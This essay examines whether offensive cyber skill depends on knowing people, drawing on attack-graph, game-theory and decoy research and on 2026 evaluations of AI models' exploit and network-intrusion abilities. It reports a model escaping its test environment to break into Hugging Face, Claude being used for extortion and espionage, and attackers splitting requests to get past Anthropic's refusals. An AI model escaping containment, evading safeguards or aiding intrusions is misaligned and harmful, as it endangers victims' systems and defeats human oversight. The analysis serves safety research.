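All of this uncertainty is about machines. People caused some of it by choosing the software and putting off updates, but an attacker can still estimate the probabilities from how often each exploit has worked before.

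A network can also change during an attack even if nobody has noticed the attacker. *Science of Cyber Security as a System of Models and Problems* (Kott, 2015) describes moving target defence, in which defenders keep altering features such as network addresses so that the attacker's information goes out of date. If the changes follow a timetable or a random number generator, the network is still a fixed target in the sense used here, because it isn't reacting to the attacker. The attacker has to scan faster and plan for shorter periods, but gains nothing from studying the administrator.

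### What changes when somebody is watching

Suppose an attacker wants the data on machine D in a network of four machines. The short route, through A to D, has two steps that each work 90 per cent of the time. The long route, through B and C to D, has three steps that each work 80 per cent of the time. The attacker can try each step only once. If nobody is watching, the short route succeeds with probability 0.9² = 81 per cent and the long route with probability 0.8³ = 51 per cent. An attacker who tries one route and falls back on the other succeeds 91 per cent of the time, whichever route comes first.

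Now suppose each step on the short route has a 30 per cent chance of alerting the administrator, who then disconnects everything. On the long route, the chance is 5 per cent per step. To get through a step, the attacker has to succeed and go unnoticed, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 on the short route and 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 on the long one.

| Plan | Success with nobody watching | Success if an alert ends the attack |
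|---|---|---|
| Short route only | 81% | 40% |
| Long route only | 51% | 44% |
| Short route, then long | 91% | 45% |
| Long route, then short | 91% | 62% |

The order of the routes now matters a great deal, and the attacker should begin with the one that looked worse. But the attacker still does not need to think about the administrator as a person, because an alert is one more chance event whose probability the attacker could learn from records of past attacks.

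This changes if the administrator decides where to look. Suppose they can watch one route closely, and will catch anyone who uses it. The attacker has time to try only one route. The attacker's chance of success is then:

| | Administrator watches short route | Administrator watches long route |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes short route | 0% | 81% |
| Attacker takes long route | 51% | 0% |

Against a rational administrator, the attacker's best strategy is to choose at random, taking the short route 39 per cent of the time and the long route 61 per cent. This succeeds 31 per cent of the time whatever the administrator does. The short route is better, but the attacker uses it less often because a rational administrator will usually be guarding it. If the attacker learns that this administrator always watches the short route, perhaps because last year's intruder used it, the attacker can take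 the long route and succeed 51 per cent of the time. Knowing the administrator's habit therefore raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, the same gain as in the game with four boxes.

Hoffmann gives several reasons for modelling only the attacker, including that a useful model of the attacker's side is hard enough to build and that once a defender notices an intrusion, "the 'game' is basically over". The example with alerts partly supports him, since a planner can account for the risk of being caught without game theory. But defenders also choose in advance where to look, and some will watch an intruder quietly instead of disconnecting the network. A later paper, *Simulated Penetration Testing and Mitigation Analysis* (Backes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017), includes the defender's choice of fixes. The defender moves first and the attacker then plans against the repaired network,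 so the attacker again faces a fixed target.

Some planners appear to anticipate an opponent without representing one in any depth. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes CADET, a program that turned an American commander's rough plan for a ground battle into a detailed one. For each action, it looked up the enemy's likely reaction in a set of rules written by experts, then looked up a reply. Nine officers graded CADET's plans and those of human staff without knowing which were which. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the staff's averaged 4.4, a difference well within chance. Because the program never looked ahead, Kott and Ownby call its apparent ability to foresee enemy moves far in advance "largely an illusion".

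An intrusion planner could use similar rules about administrators. Someone who understood administrators would have to write the rules, but the planner could follow them without that understanding. Kott and Ownby also list what CADET could not handle, including deception, emotion, mistakes and the effects of how an organisation makes decisions. A NATO team that included Kott thought cyber defence had a similar gap. In *Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense* (2017), Lange, Kott and colleagues advised governments to minimise spending on attack graphs and encouraged academic research on how attackers and defenders think.

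### When to use a stored exploit

An intruder also has to decide when to attack. Using an exploit may reveal it to the defender, who can then fix the flaw, but somebody else may find and fix the flaw while the exploit sits unused. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, describe this trade-off with two probabilities:

- *Persistence* (P) is the chance that an exploit will still work in the next period, say a year later, if its owner does not use it now.
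- *Stealth* (S) is the chance that it will still work in the next period if its owner does use it now.

The owner knows what a successful attack would be worth today, which Axelrod and Iliev call the stakes, but knows only how likely various stakes are in future. The best policy is to wait until the stakes reach some threshold T. Let p be the chance that they reach it in a given period, G the average gain when they do, and w the value today of a gain of 1 next period. The value V of the exploit is then

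V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

The first part covers periods when the owner uses the exploit and may be able to use it again. The second covers periods when the owner waits. Solving for V gives

V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

Suppose the stakes each year are the roll of a six-sided die, with w = 0.9 and P = 0.8. The exploit has a stealth of only 0.1, so using it nearly always gives it away. If the owner waits for a roll of 3 or more, the chance of such a roll (p) is 2/3 and the average stakes when it comes (G) are 4.5. The value is then 3 / (0.28 + 0.42), or about 4.29, the highest for any threshold. If stealth were 0.8, using the exploit would be no riskier than keeping it, so the owner should use it every year.

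| Lowest roll at which the owner attacks | Value if stealth is 0.1 | Value if stealth is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 12.50 |
| 3 | 4.29 | 10.71 |
| 6 | 2.60 | 3.57 |

The same exploit for the same program could be in both columns, but it is worth nearly three times as much against a defender who is slow to notice it. Axelrod and Iliev say that both probabilities depend partly on the target's capacity and vigilance, so an owner needs strategic knowledge to value an exploit, even if building it took only technical knowledge.

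That strategic knowledge can be quite crude. Axelrod and Iliev suggest starting from averages, such as the 312 days that a typical attack using a flaw unknown to the software's maker lasted. They also cite a finding that others independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of certain browser flaws within three years, which implies a persistence close to 1. That estimate is probably too high now that AI systems can find flaws that people missed for decades. In their die example with stealth at half of persistence, the owner should wait for a 4 if persistence is 1, but should attack on any roll if persistence is 0.3. More searching for flaws therefore gives owners a reason to use their exploits sooner.

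Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of its 5,000 centrifuges. Stuxnet relied on four previously unknown flaws, and fixing any of them could have made it useless, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers made it stealthy by stopping the control panel from showing that the centrifuges had changed speed, and it went undetected for 17 months. With low persistence, good stealth and high stakes, the model predicts immediate use, and Stuxnet apparently was used immediately. This supports the model only weakly, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated persistence, stealth and stakes after the event. But the case shows that stealth can depend on knowing what a plant's operators will look at.

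The model treats the target's behaviour as fixed probabilities, so the target never makes a choice. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) lets the target choose how to respond after an attack. The best response depends on whether the target can identify the attacker and has a workable way to punish them. An attacker who expects punishment may leave a good exploit unused, for reasons that an analysis of the target's software would not reveal.

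### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016 seven machines attacked one another in Las Vegas for more than eight hours without human help. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the contest to encourage automatic defence. It supplied programs that nobody had analysed before and that contained deliberate flaws (DARPA, 2016). Each machine had to find the flaws, repair its own copies of the programs and exploit its rivals' copies. Mayhem, from the company ForAllSecure, won the first prize of $2 million. Xandra won $1 million for second place, and Mechanical Phish, built by the team Shellphish, won $750,000 for third.

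A machine gained points for each successful attack and lost them when a rival's attack succeeded, according to *The Cyber Grand Challenge* by GrammaTech, one of the companies behind Xandra. GrammaTech attributes Xandra's second place to good defence and good availability (keeping the programs running properly), with only average attacking. Because availability mattered, machines had to decide whether a patch was worthwhile. ForAllSecure's chief executive Brumley (2018) notes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that a machine might do better to leave a flaw alone if the patch hurt performance.

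Brumley also helped work out how much a better strategy could have raised Shellphish's score. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models a contest between two players, neither of whom knows whether the other has found a given flaw. In each round, a player who knows of the flaw can attack, release a patch or save the flaw for later. Attacking and patching both reveal information. A victim may capture the exploit and use it against the attacker, which Bao and colleagues call ricocheting, and a rival may study a patch to find the flaw it repairs.

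Bao and colleagues found cases where neither player should attack, whereas in earlier models at least one always should. In one case, the first player finds flaws quickly but gains only 2 points a round from attacking. The second gains 20 and can capture and reuse nine exploits in ten. The first player shouldn't attack, because the second would probably reuse the exploit and do more harm with it. Keeping the flaw secret is also dangerous, since the second player may find it. Releasing a patch is safe, because both players can finish installing it in 10 rounds, while turning the patch into an exploit takes 20. If neither player could reuse captured exploits, both should attack as soon as they find the flaw.

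Shellphish's machine had attacked and patched straight away. Bao and colleagues used data from the first 15 of the contest's 95 rounds to estimate what each side could do, then calculated the score that the same machine would have got with better choices. The score rose from 254,452 points to 268,543. That would have moved Shellphish from third place to second, won it another $250,000, and put it within 1,500 points of the winner. The gain is only 5.5 per cent, but it equals about two-fifths of the gap between first and last place. In a similar test on the last rounds, part of the improvement came from the modified player withdrawing some of its patches after measuring how much they reduced availability.

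The comparison isolates strategy fairly well, because the machine's exploits and patches stay the same. However, Bao and colleagues reused the other teams' recorded moves, and real rivals might have responded to the new strategy. They also assume that players are rational and don't deceive each other, for example by never attacking so that they seem bad at writing exploits. Within those limits, the strategy required scores, probabilities and a method for solving games, but no knowledge of human beings.

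### Decoys and the people they fool

Real intruders and defenders deceive each other. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argued in 2015 that people who think the internet favours attackers mistake ease of deception for ease of attack. An intruder usually has to pass as a legitimate user or program and avoid discovery for as long as the operation lasts. This is harder in a complicated organisation, where a mistake may ruin the operation or bring retaliation. Defenders can also deceive, by hiding what is valuable and planting false targets, and an intruder who relies on appearances is easy to mislead.

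*The Tularosa study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, tested this on more than 130 people who attack networks for a living, and the researchers believed it was the largest experiment of its kind. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, by Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), analysed the results for 123 of them. Each spent a day working alone on an identical copy of a network with 50 real machines. For about half of them, the network also had 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines would but could not be broken into. The experimenters told some participants in each half that there might be deception on the network.

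One measure of progress was how often each person tried EternalBlue, a well-known exploit, against real machines, some of which were vulnerable to it. The last column gives the average number of alarms these attempts would have set off in a standard detection system.

| Decoys on the network? | Told there might be deception? | People | EternalBlue alarms on real machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35 | 3.87 |
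| No | Yes | 28 | 3.82 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 2.90 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 0.87 |

On the networks with decoys, 52 per cent of the typed commands that contained a machine's address contained a decoy's address. Everyone on those networks set off a decoy's alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Thirteen people on the networks without decoys stole valuable files, compared with six on the networks with them, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

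The decoys hindered people most when the experimenters had warned them, so secrecy was not essential. The warned group also touched its first decoy sooner, after about 12 minutes compared with 21 for the unwarned group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warning sent people hunting for the deception, and one participant reported wasting a lot of time that way. The shorter time could also mean that the warning made decoys worse at delaying an attack, though the other measures fit the first explanation better. Warning people about decoys that did not exist had no statistically significant effect on their progress, although one person in that group complained that the network was full of deception.

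No human defended these networks, and the decoys never adapted. The networks still misled professionals because their designers had predicted what an attacker would believe. The attacker needs some strategic knowledge even though nobody is responding, as with code that a developer has scrambled in advance.

An attacker may need to know little about defenders to allow for decoys. If half the machines on a network are decoys, an exploit might work on 60 per cent of the real machines that look vulnerable and always fail on the decoys. When it fails on a machine, the chance that the machine is a decoy rises from 50 per cent to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 71 per cent. An attacker can make this calculation knowing only that defenders use decoys and roughly how many. Many of the professionals did not reason this way. The group that faced decoys without a warning received 3,015 failure messages from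 EternalBlue, while each of the other groups received about 1,100. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that people kept retrying because they blamed themselves or their tools. A system without that habit might waste less effort, so not understanding human psychology need not make an attacker easier to fool.

The experiment probably exaggerates some effects and understates others. Participants had one day, whereas more than half of them usually had a week or longer, and they faced no punishment if caught. More time might have helped them recognise the decoys. Only one person correctly identified any, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. Decoys that let an intruder appear to break in might have worked better. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also compared the groups on many measures and left out most of the comparisons that showed no significant difference, so individual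 results near the significance threshold deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

### Social engineering

*Social engineering* means getting people to do something that helps an attack, such as revealing a password or running a harmful program. The attacker has to predict or influence a person's decision. Studying the target's code can't replace this step, although the attacker may be able to avoid it by finding a software flaw instead.

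Even so, an attacker can make some progress with very little knowledge of people. If one person in a hundred responds to a fraudulent message, sending 500 gives a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one response. The sender needs a message that has worked before and a count of how often it worked.

Phishing works much better when the attacker knows something about each recipient. In an experiment that Tom Jagatic and colleagues at Indiana University published in 2007, students received an email asking them to enter their university password on a website. When the email appeared to come from a stranger at the university, 16 per cent did so, compared with 72 per cent when it appeared to come from a friend. The only extra information was a list of who knew whom, which the researchers had collected from public web pages. To see how the list could be used, they had to understand that people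 trust their friends.

A conversation demands more of the attacker, who has to keep track of what the other person believes and adjust to each reply. In 2015 Hoffmann called such attacks a formidable challenge and observed that simulating them could include the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. Markus Huber and colleagues had already tried automating them in 2009, when they connected the chatbot ALICE to a simple program that talked to Facebook users. Today's language models can hold such conversations fluently, but a system trained without human writing would still face the difficulty Hoffmann described.

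Such a system could still include people in its plans. Attack graphs can represent human actions alongside software flaws, and one early planning model covered insiders who looked over a colleague's shoulder. A planner can give "an employee opens the attachment" a 10 per cent chance of success, just as it gives an exploit a probability of working. It could then choose a route that avoids the step, or leave a human accomplice to write the email.

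## Offensive skill in current AI systems

The attack planners that Hoffmann surveyed needed people to supply the exploits and the odds that each would work. Leading language models can now find flaws, write exploits and combine them into a break-in. Their rapid improvement during 2026 is evidence about whether offensive skill comes from technical ability or a better understanding of people.

### Skills that Anthropic did not set out to teach

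When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to find or exploit vulnerabilities. They attribute its skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and the ability to carry on with a long task unaided. The same improvements made the model better at fixing vulnerabilities.

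The model received a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, along with a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. It read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and tried again if it was wrong. Another copy of the model then checked whether the reported flaw was real and important. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for ways to run code on other people's machines, and by morning it had produced complete, working exploits.

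An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. It tried several hundred times to turn those flaws into exploits and succeeded twice. In the same test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partial control in 29 more attempts. The target was a program that imitates one of Firefox's processes without the sandbox and other layers that protect a real browser, so none of the 181 exploits would have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

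Carlini and colleagues also ran the models once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where outside data enters a program) in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash each model caused from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases and level 2 in about 100, but level 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the lowest two levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5.

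The new model's total at the bottom of the scale was a little more than twice that of the older models, and its total at the top was ten, compared with zero for the older models. The models differed most in what they could do after causing a crash, which Heelan had argued is only the starting point for an exploit.

### Tedious defences and hard barriers

The 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw lets a stranger on the internet take complete control of a machine that shares files over a network. It is a buffer overflow, a type of error that hackers were already exploiting in the 1990s. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the exploit in several hours, without human help after the initial request.

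Several defences normally stop an attack like this, but none applied here. A compiler can place a check value beside a buffer so that the program can detect when the value is overwritten. FreeBSD's developers used a setting that adds this check only to functions that hold arrays of characters, and the programmer had declared this buffer as an array of integers. FreeBSD also loads its kernel at the same memory address every time, so the attacker did not have to discover the address. Carlini and colleagues admit that from the source code alone, they might have judged the flaw unexploitable. Anyone who relied on what FreeBSD's developers believed about their defences would also have wrongly concluded that the flaw was unexploitable.

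Carlini and colleagues distinguish mitigations that block an attack from those that only make it tedious. Randomising memory addresses, for example, blocks an attacker who has no way to learn them. The researchers expect the mitigations that only add tedium to become much weaker, because models get through tedious steps quickly when someone runs many copies at once.

A defender who relies on an attack being tedious assumes that attackers will get bored, run out of time or find an easier victim. That was a sound assumption about human attackers, but it fails against a machine. A decoy might fail for much the same reason, if it exploits a human habit that the machine lacks.

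Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that an outsider could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did better when it started from an ordinary user's account. In nearly a dozen cases it gained full control of the machine by combining two, three or four vulnerabilities, often using one to get past the randomised memory addresses. So even a hard barrier may stop an attacker only until they find another flaw.

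Carlini and colleagues then gave the model a list of 100 publicly known Linux flaws. It picked 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

### Whether the jump was overstated

Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound impressive, and sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the public evidence and separates developing exploits from finding flaws.

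Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index for exploit development. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Testers had disagreed about how close the two models were, partly because some had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and partly because several of the older benchmarks were too easy to show a difference.

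*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on harder benchmarks. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice using 21 of them, while no other model did so with any in the standard set-up. ExploitGym uses 898 known flaws, allows two hours for each and switches off some defences. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI assumes that only about 65 per cent of these flaws could be exploited in this way, which would put the success rates at roughly 27 and 3 per cent.

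One of the ExploitBench results is hard to explain as imitation. The public exploits for one V8 flaw worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, and the developer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed a more reliable approach but dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview used that approach, although nobody had published it.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded across 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to people searching for flaws, and more searching with older models might have found many of the same ones. The startup AISLE said some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may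 be easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improves on them by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Carlini and colleagues have some evidence for the better severity judgements, since professional reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, completing 36.7 per cent of runs on a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, compared with 29.2 per cent.

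The clearest improvement was in exploit development, arguably the most purely technical of the activities. An improvement driven by better knowledge of people would more likely have appeared in intrusion planning.

### Simulated networks with nobody on guard

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

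A later version of the model, which AISI tested in May, also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the figures. By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder network (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

| Network | Model | Attempts that reached the goal |
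|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

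The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalise models for actions that would set off alarms, so a success rate of 30 per cent may overstate how well a model would do in practice. An attacker who can make five fresh attempts has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure alerts an administrator who disconnects the network, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

Zero Energy is closer to a well-run company's network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it did not contain a weak path for models to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and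 cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI gave the models only the objective. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier networks. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that their work drew on technical knowledge of protocol analysis, operating system internals, and cryptography.

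Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but it had no security team, and no human or AI responded to the attack. It also had no real users, so the models could not trick an employee or exploit somebody's bad habits. Software that blocks suspicious programs reacts to an intruder, but a model can learn its rules by experiment if they stay the same. The test therefore provides a lot of evidence about technical skill and planning, but almost none about how the models would do against an opponent who responds.

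Some other features made the network easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network, and AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which normally make them refuse such work. The network was still hard enough that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

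Other tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that its abilities did not all improve together. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers several sets of challenges from Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive skills:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
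| Long attack scenarios that require planning and recovery from failure | 27% | 59% |

Evasion, the skill here that depends most on somebody looking for the attacker, hardly changed. This is weak evidence that skill at breaking in doesn't automatically bring skill at avoiding detection. The first three rows cover only 22 challenges in total, though, and evading a detection program may be as technical as exploiting one. The last row shows a large improvement in planning, which a model can use whether or not anyone is watching.

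On another of Irregular's benchmarks, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but none at the hardest level. Irregular concluded that the model could not yet break into fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result, because a company network has many machines and settings that an attacker can exploit in combination, even when its owner has followed good practice.

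OpenAI classes GPT-6.2 Astra's offensive ability as "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, and AISI said its results support that rating for both Astra models. A model reaches this level if it can either develop exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a broad goal. "Strategies" here means plans of any kind, and a model could meet the second condition on a network like Zero Energy without predicting what any person would do.

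### Decisions about people in real attacks

Thomas Dullien, who defined the weird machine and also writes as Halvar Flake, has a maxim that all offensive problems are technical problems. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre quoted it in September 2026, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Real attacks test the maxim better than simulated ones because their victims can respond.

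The clearest counterexample is an extortion campaign described in Anthropic's threat report of August 2025. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. Claude helped with technical steps such as scanning networks and collecting passwords. It also studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote threatening notes for each victim. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

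Setting a ransom requires predicting what the victim will pay. If one victim in ten would pay $500,000 and six in ten would pay $100,000, the smaller demand earns more on average. The best figure depends on what the victim can afford, how much it fears publicity and whether it will call the police. Claude did part of this work, so current models can do strategic tasks as well as technical ones. Anthropic's account doesn't establish how good Claude's judgements were, since a human was directing the operation and nobody could compare the demands with what the victims would have paid.

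In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that humans stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. According to the summary in Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, people set the objectives and rough limits, while the system handled reconnaissance, exploitation, movement between machines and data collection.

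That division fits the distinction between technical and strategic knowledge fairly well, but the percentages are misleading. If a person makes only five decisions in an attack of a thousand steps, the machine has done more than 99 per cent of the steps, but the person may still have decided whom to attack, when to go further and when to stop.

The humans also had to deceive Anthropic. Their software split the campaign into thousands of small requests that each looked like an ordinary security task, and they told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm. This required them to predict what Claude would refuse and what Anthropic's staff would notice. Anthropic was an opponent that could respond by closing their accounts, and the attackers seem to have put much of their strategic effort into deceiving it.

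More recent attacks have involved less human direction. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which a model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen sells security services and urges the American government to spend more on them, so its claim that the model has "become the attacker" deserves some caution. The steps the report describes are technical. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

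So far, AI seems to help ordinary criminals mainly by making attacks faster and cheaper. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. None of them exploited a new kind of weakness, and the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. Attackers who can try known methods on thousands of organisations have less need to understand any particular target.

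Deciding what to do may still be harder for models than doing it. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 could find bugs and write exploits but still struggled to choose what to do, which Axios called the hardest part of hacking. GPT-6 Astra's results on long scenarios suggest that this weakness has since shrunk, at least when there are no active defenders.

### What training on human writing conceals

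All these models learned from human writing, so their success does not show that a model with no knowledge of people would do as well. Carlini and colleagues credit language models' skill partly to an encyclopaedic knowledge of earlier bugs. When they asked Mythos Preview to exploit certain known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published guides. To rule out memorisation, they tested it on flaws that nobody had discovered. It could still have learned from human experts what such flaws tend to look like and how to search for them.

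Much of what a model learns from its training data is technical knowledge that people wrote down, like the contents of a chemistry textbook. But the data also contains arguments, novels and programmers' complaints about deadlines, and a finished exploit does not show which of these the model used. For example, a model might choose which file to examine first based on what the code does, or based on signs that the programmer was rushed.

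Like Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 learned from human writing and could discuss people fluently, yet it produced only two Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts. Knowledge of people is therefore not enough to make a good exploit developer. It could still be necessary, because Mythos Preview may also understand people better than Opus 4.6 does, and both models learned to reason largely from human writing.

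The instructions also relied on some shared understanding. Anthropic's final check on each bug report was whether the bug was "real and interesting", and what counts as interesting depends on who uses the software and what they would mind losing. In Zero Energy, by contrast, the goal was to recover one particular stored value, which a program can check. A model that knew nothing about people might be just as good at recovering that value, but someone would have to tell it which bugs matter.

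## What a code model without knowledge of people could still do

A developer who wanted a system that knows nothing about people might try training it only on code. This would be a narrow version of the STEM AI that Hubinger described. The argument for allowing code goes like this:

1. Dangerous strategic knowledge consists of human models.
2. Code contains no human models.
3. Offensive security work needs human models.
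4. So a model trained only on code is safe.

A model with no information about people would struggle to manipulate its overseers. It would also struggle to break into computers if hacking requires such information. The argument that the model is safe could therefore hold for manipulation but fail for hacking.

### Strategy without people

Whether dangerous strategic knowledge consists of human models depends on what counts as a human model. In the broad sense, even a model of a perfectly rational player counts, like the one General Kenney could use to predict the Japanese fleet's route. It is then almost true by definition that such knowledge consists of human models. But public code also contains human models in this sense, because it includes chess engines, poker programs and auction-bidding software, which calculate good replies to an opponent.

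In a narrower sense, a human model represents people's particular habits, feelings and mistakes. Chess engines contain little of that, but much dangerous strategy doesn't need it, including the strategy Bao and colleagues worked out for the Cyber Grand Challenge. So the narrower definition doesn't make both claims true either.

A developer could leave out games and auctions as well. That would still leave ordinary software that deals with uncooperative strangers, such as a mail server that slows down anyone who sends too many messages, or a file-sharing program that favours users who share in return. A model could learn from these that other agents exist and respond to incentives.

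### What code reveals about its authors

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers, especially if the designer tailored them to represent a human problem. Code probably reveals much more about people than a puzzle does. Payroll software shows that people work for money and expect it at regular intervals. Login software often locks an account after a few wrong passwords, which suggests that owners usually remember their password within a few tries and that strangers try to guess it.

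Some programs model human behaviour. A shop's recommendation software predicts what a customer will buy next, a spam filter may contain phrases that fraudsters use, and a password checker may include a list of common passwords to reject. A developer who limited a model's training data to code would still admit all of these programs.

Code also carries information about the individuals who wrote it. *Code stylometry* is the study of programmers' styles, usually to work out who wrote a program. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) used entries to Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems. If the problems differed, a classifier might tell programmers apart by what their programs do, such as Alice's network code and Bob's menus, instead of by their style.

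The researchers turned each program into a long list of numbers, such as how often certain words appeared and how deeply loops were nested. Many of the numbers came from the program's *abstract syntax tree*, a diagram of how its parts fit together, which stays the same if someone changes the comments or the spacing. The researchers then trained 300 decision trees to predict by vote who had written each program. They used eight programs by each of 250 people for training, at about 70 lines a program, and a ninth by each person for testing. The predictions were correct 95 per cent of the time when everyone had solved the same nine problems, and 98 per cent when the problems differed.

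A compiled program can still reveal who wrote it, even though a compiler discards comments and many names and may rearrange much of the rest. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015, final version 2018), Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that much of a programmer's style remains. They used standard tools to turn compiled programs back into something like source code. The result often looked unlike the original, but they could use it to predict the original's stylistic features fairly well. They also tried to identify programmers from a leaked hacker forum, where four members had linked to programs of their own. The method correctly identified the three who had supplied enough samples, and correctly rejected the fourth person's program as not the work of any of those three. They assumed that the investigator knows which compiler the programmer used, and they did not test programs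 with several authors.

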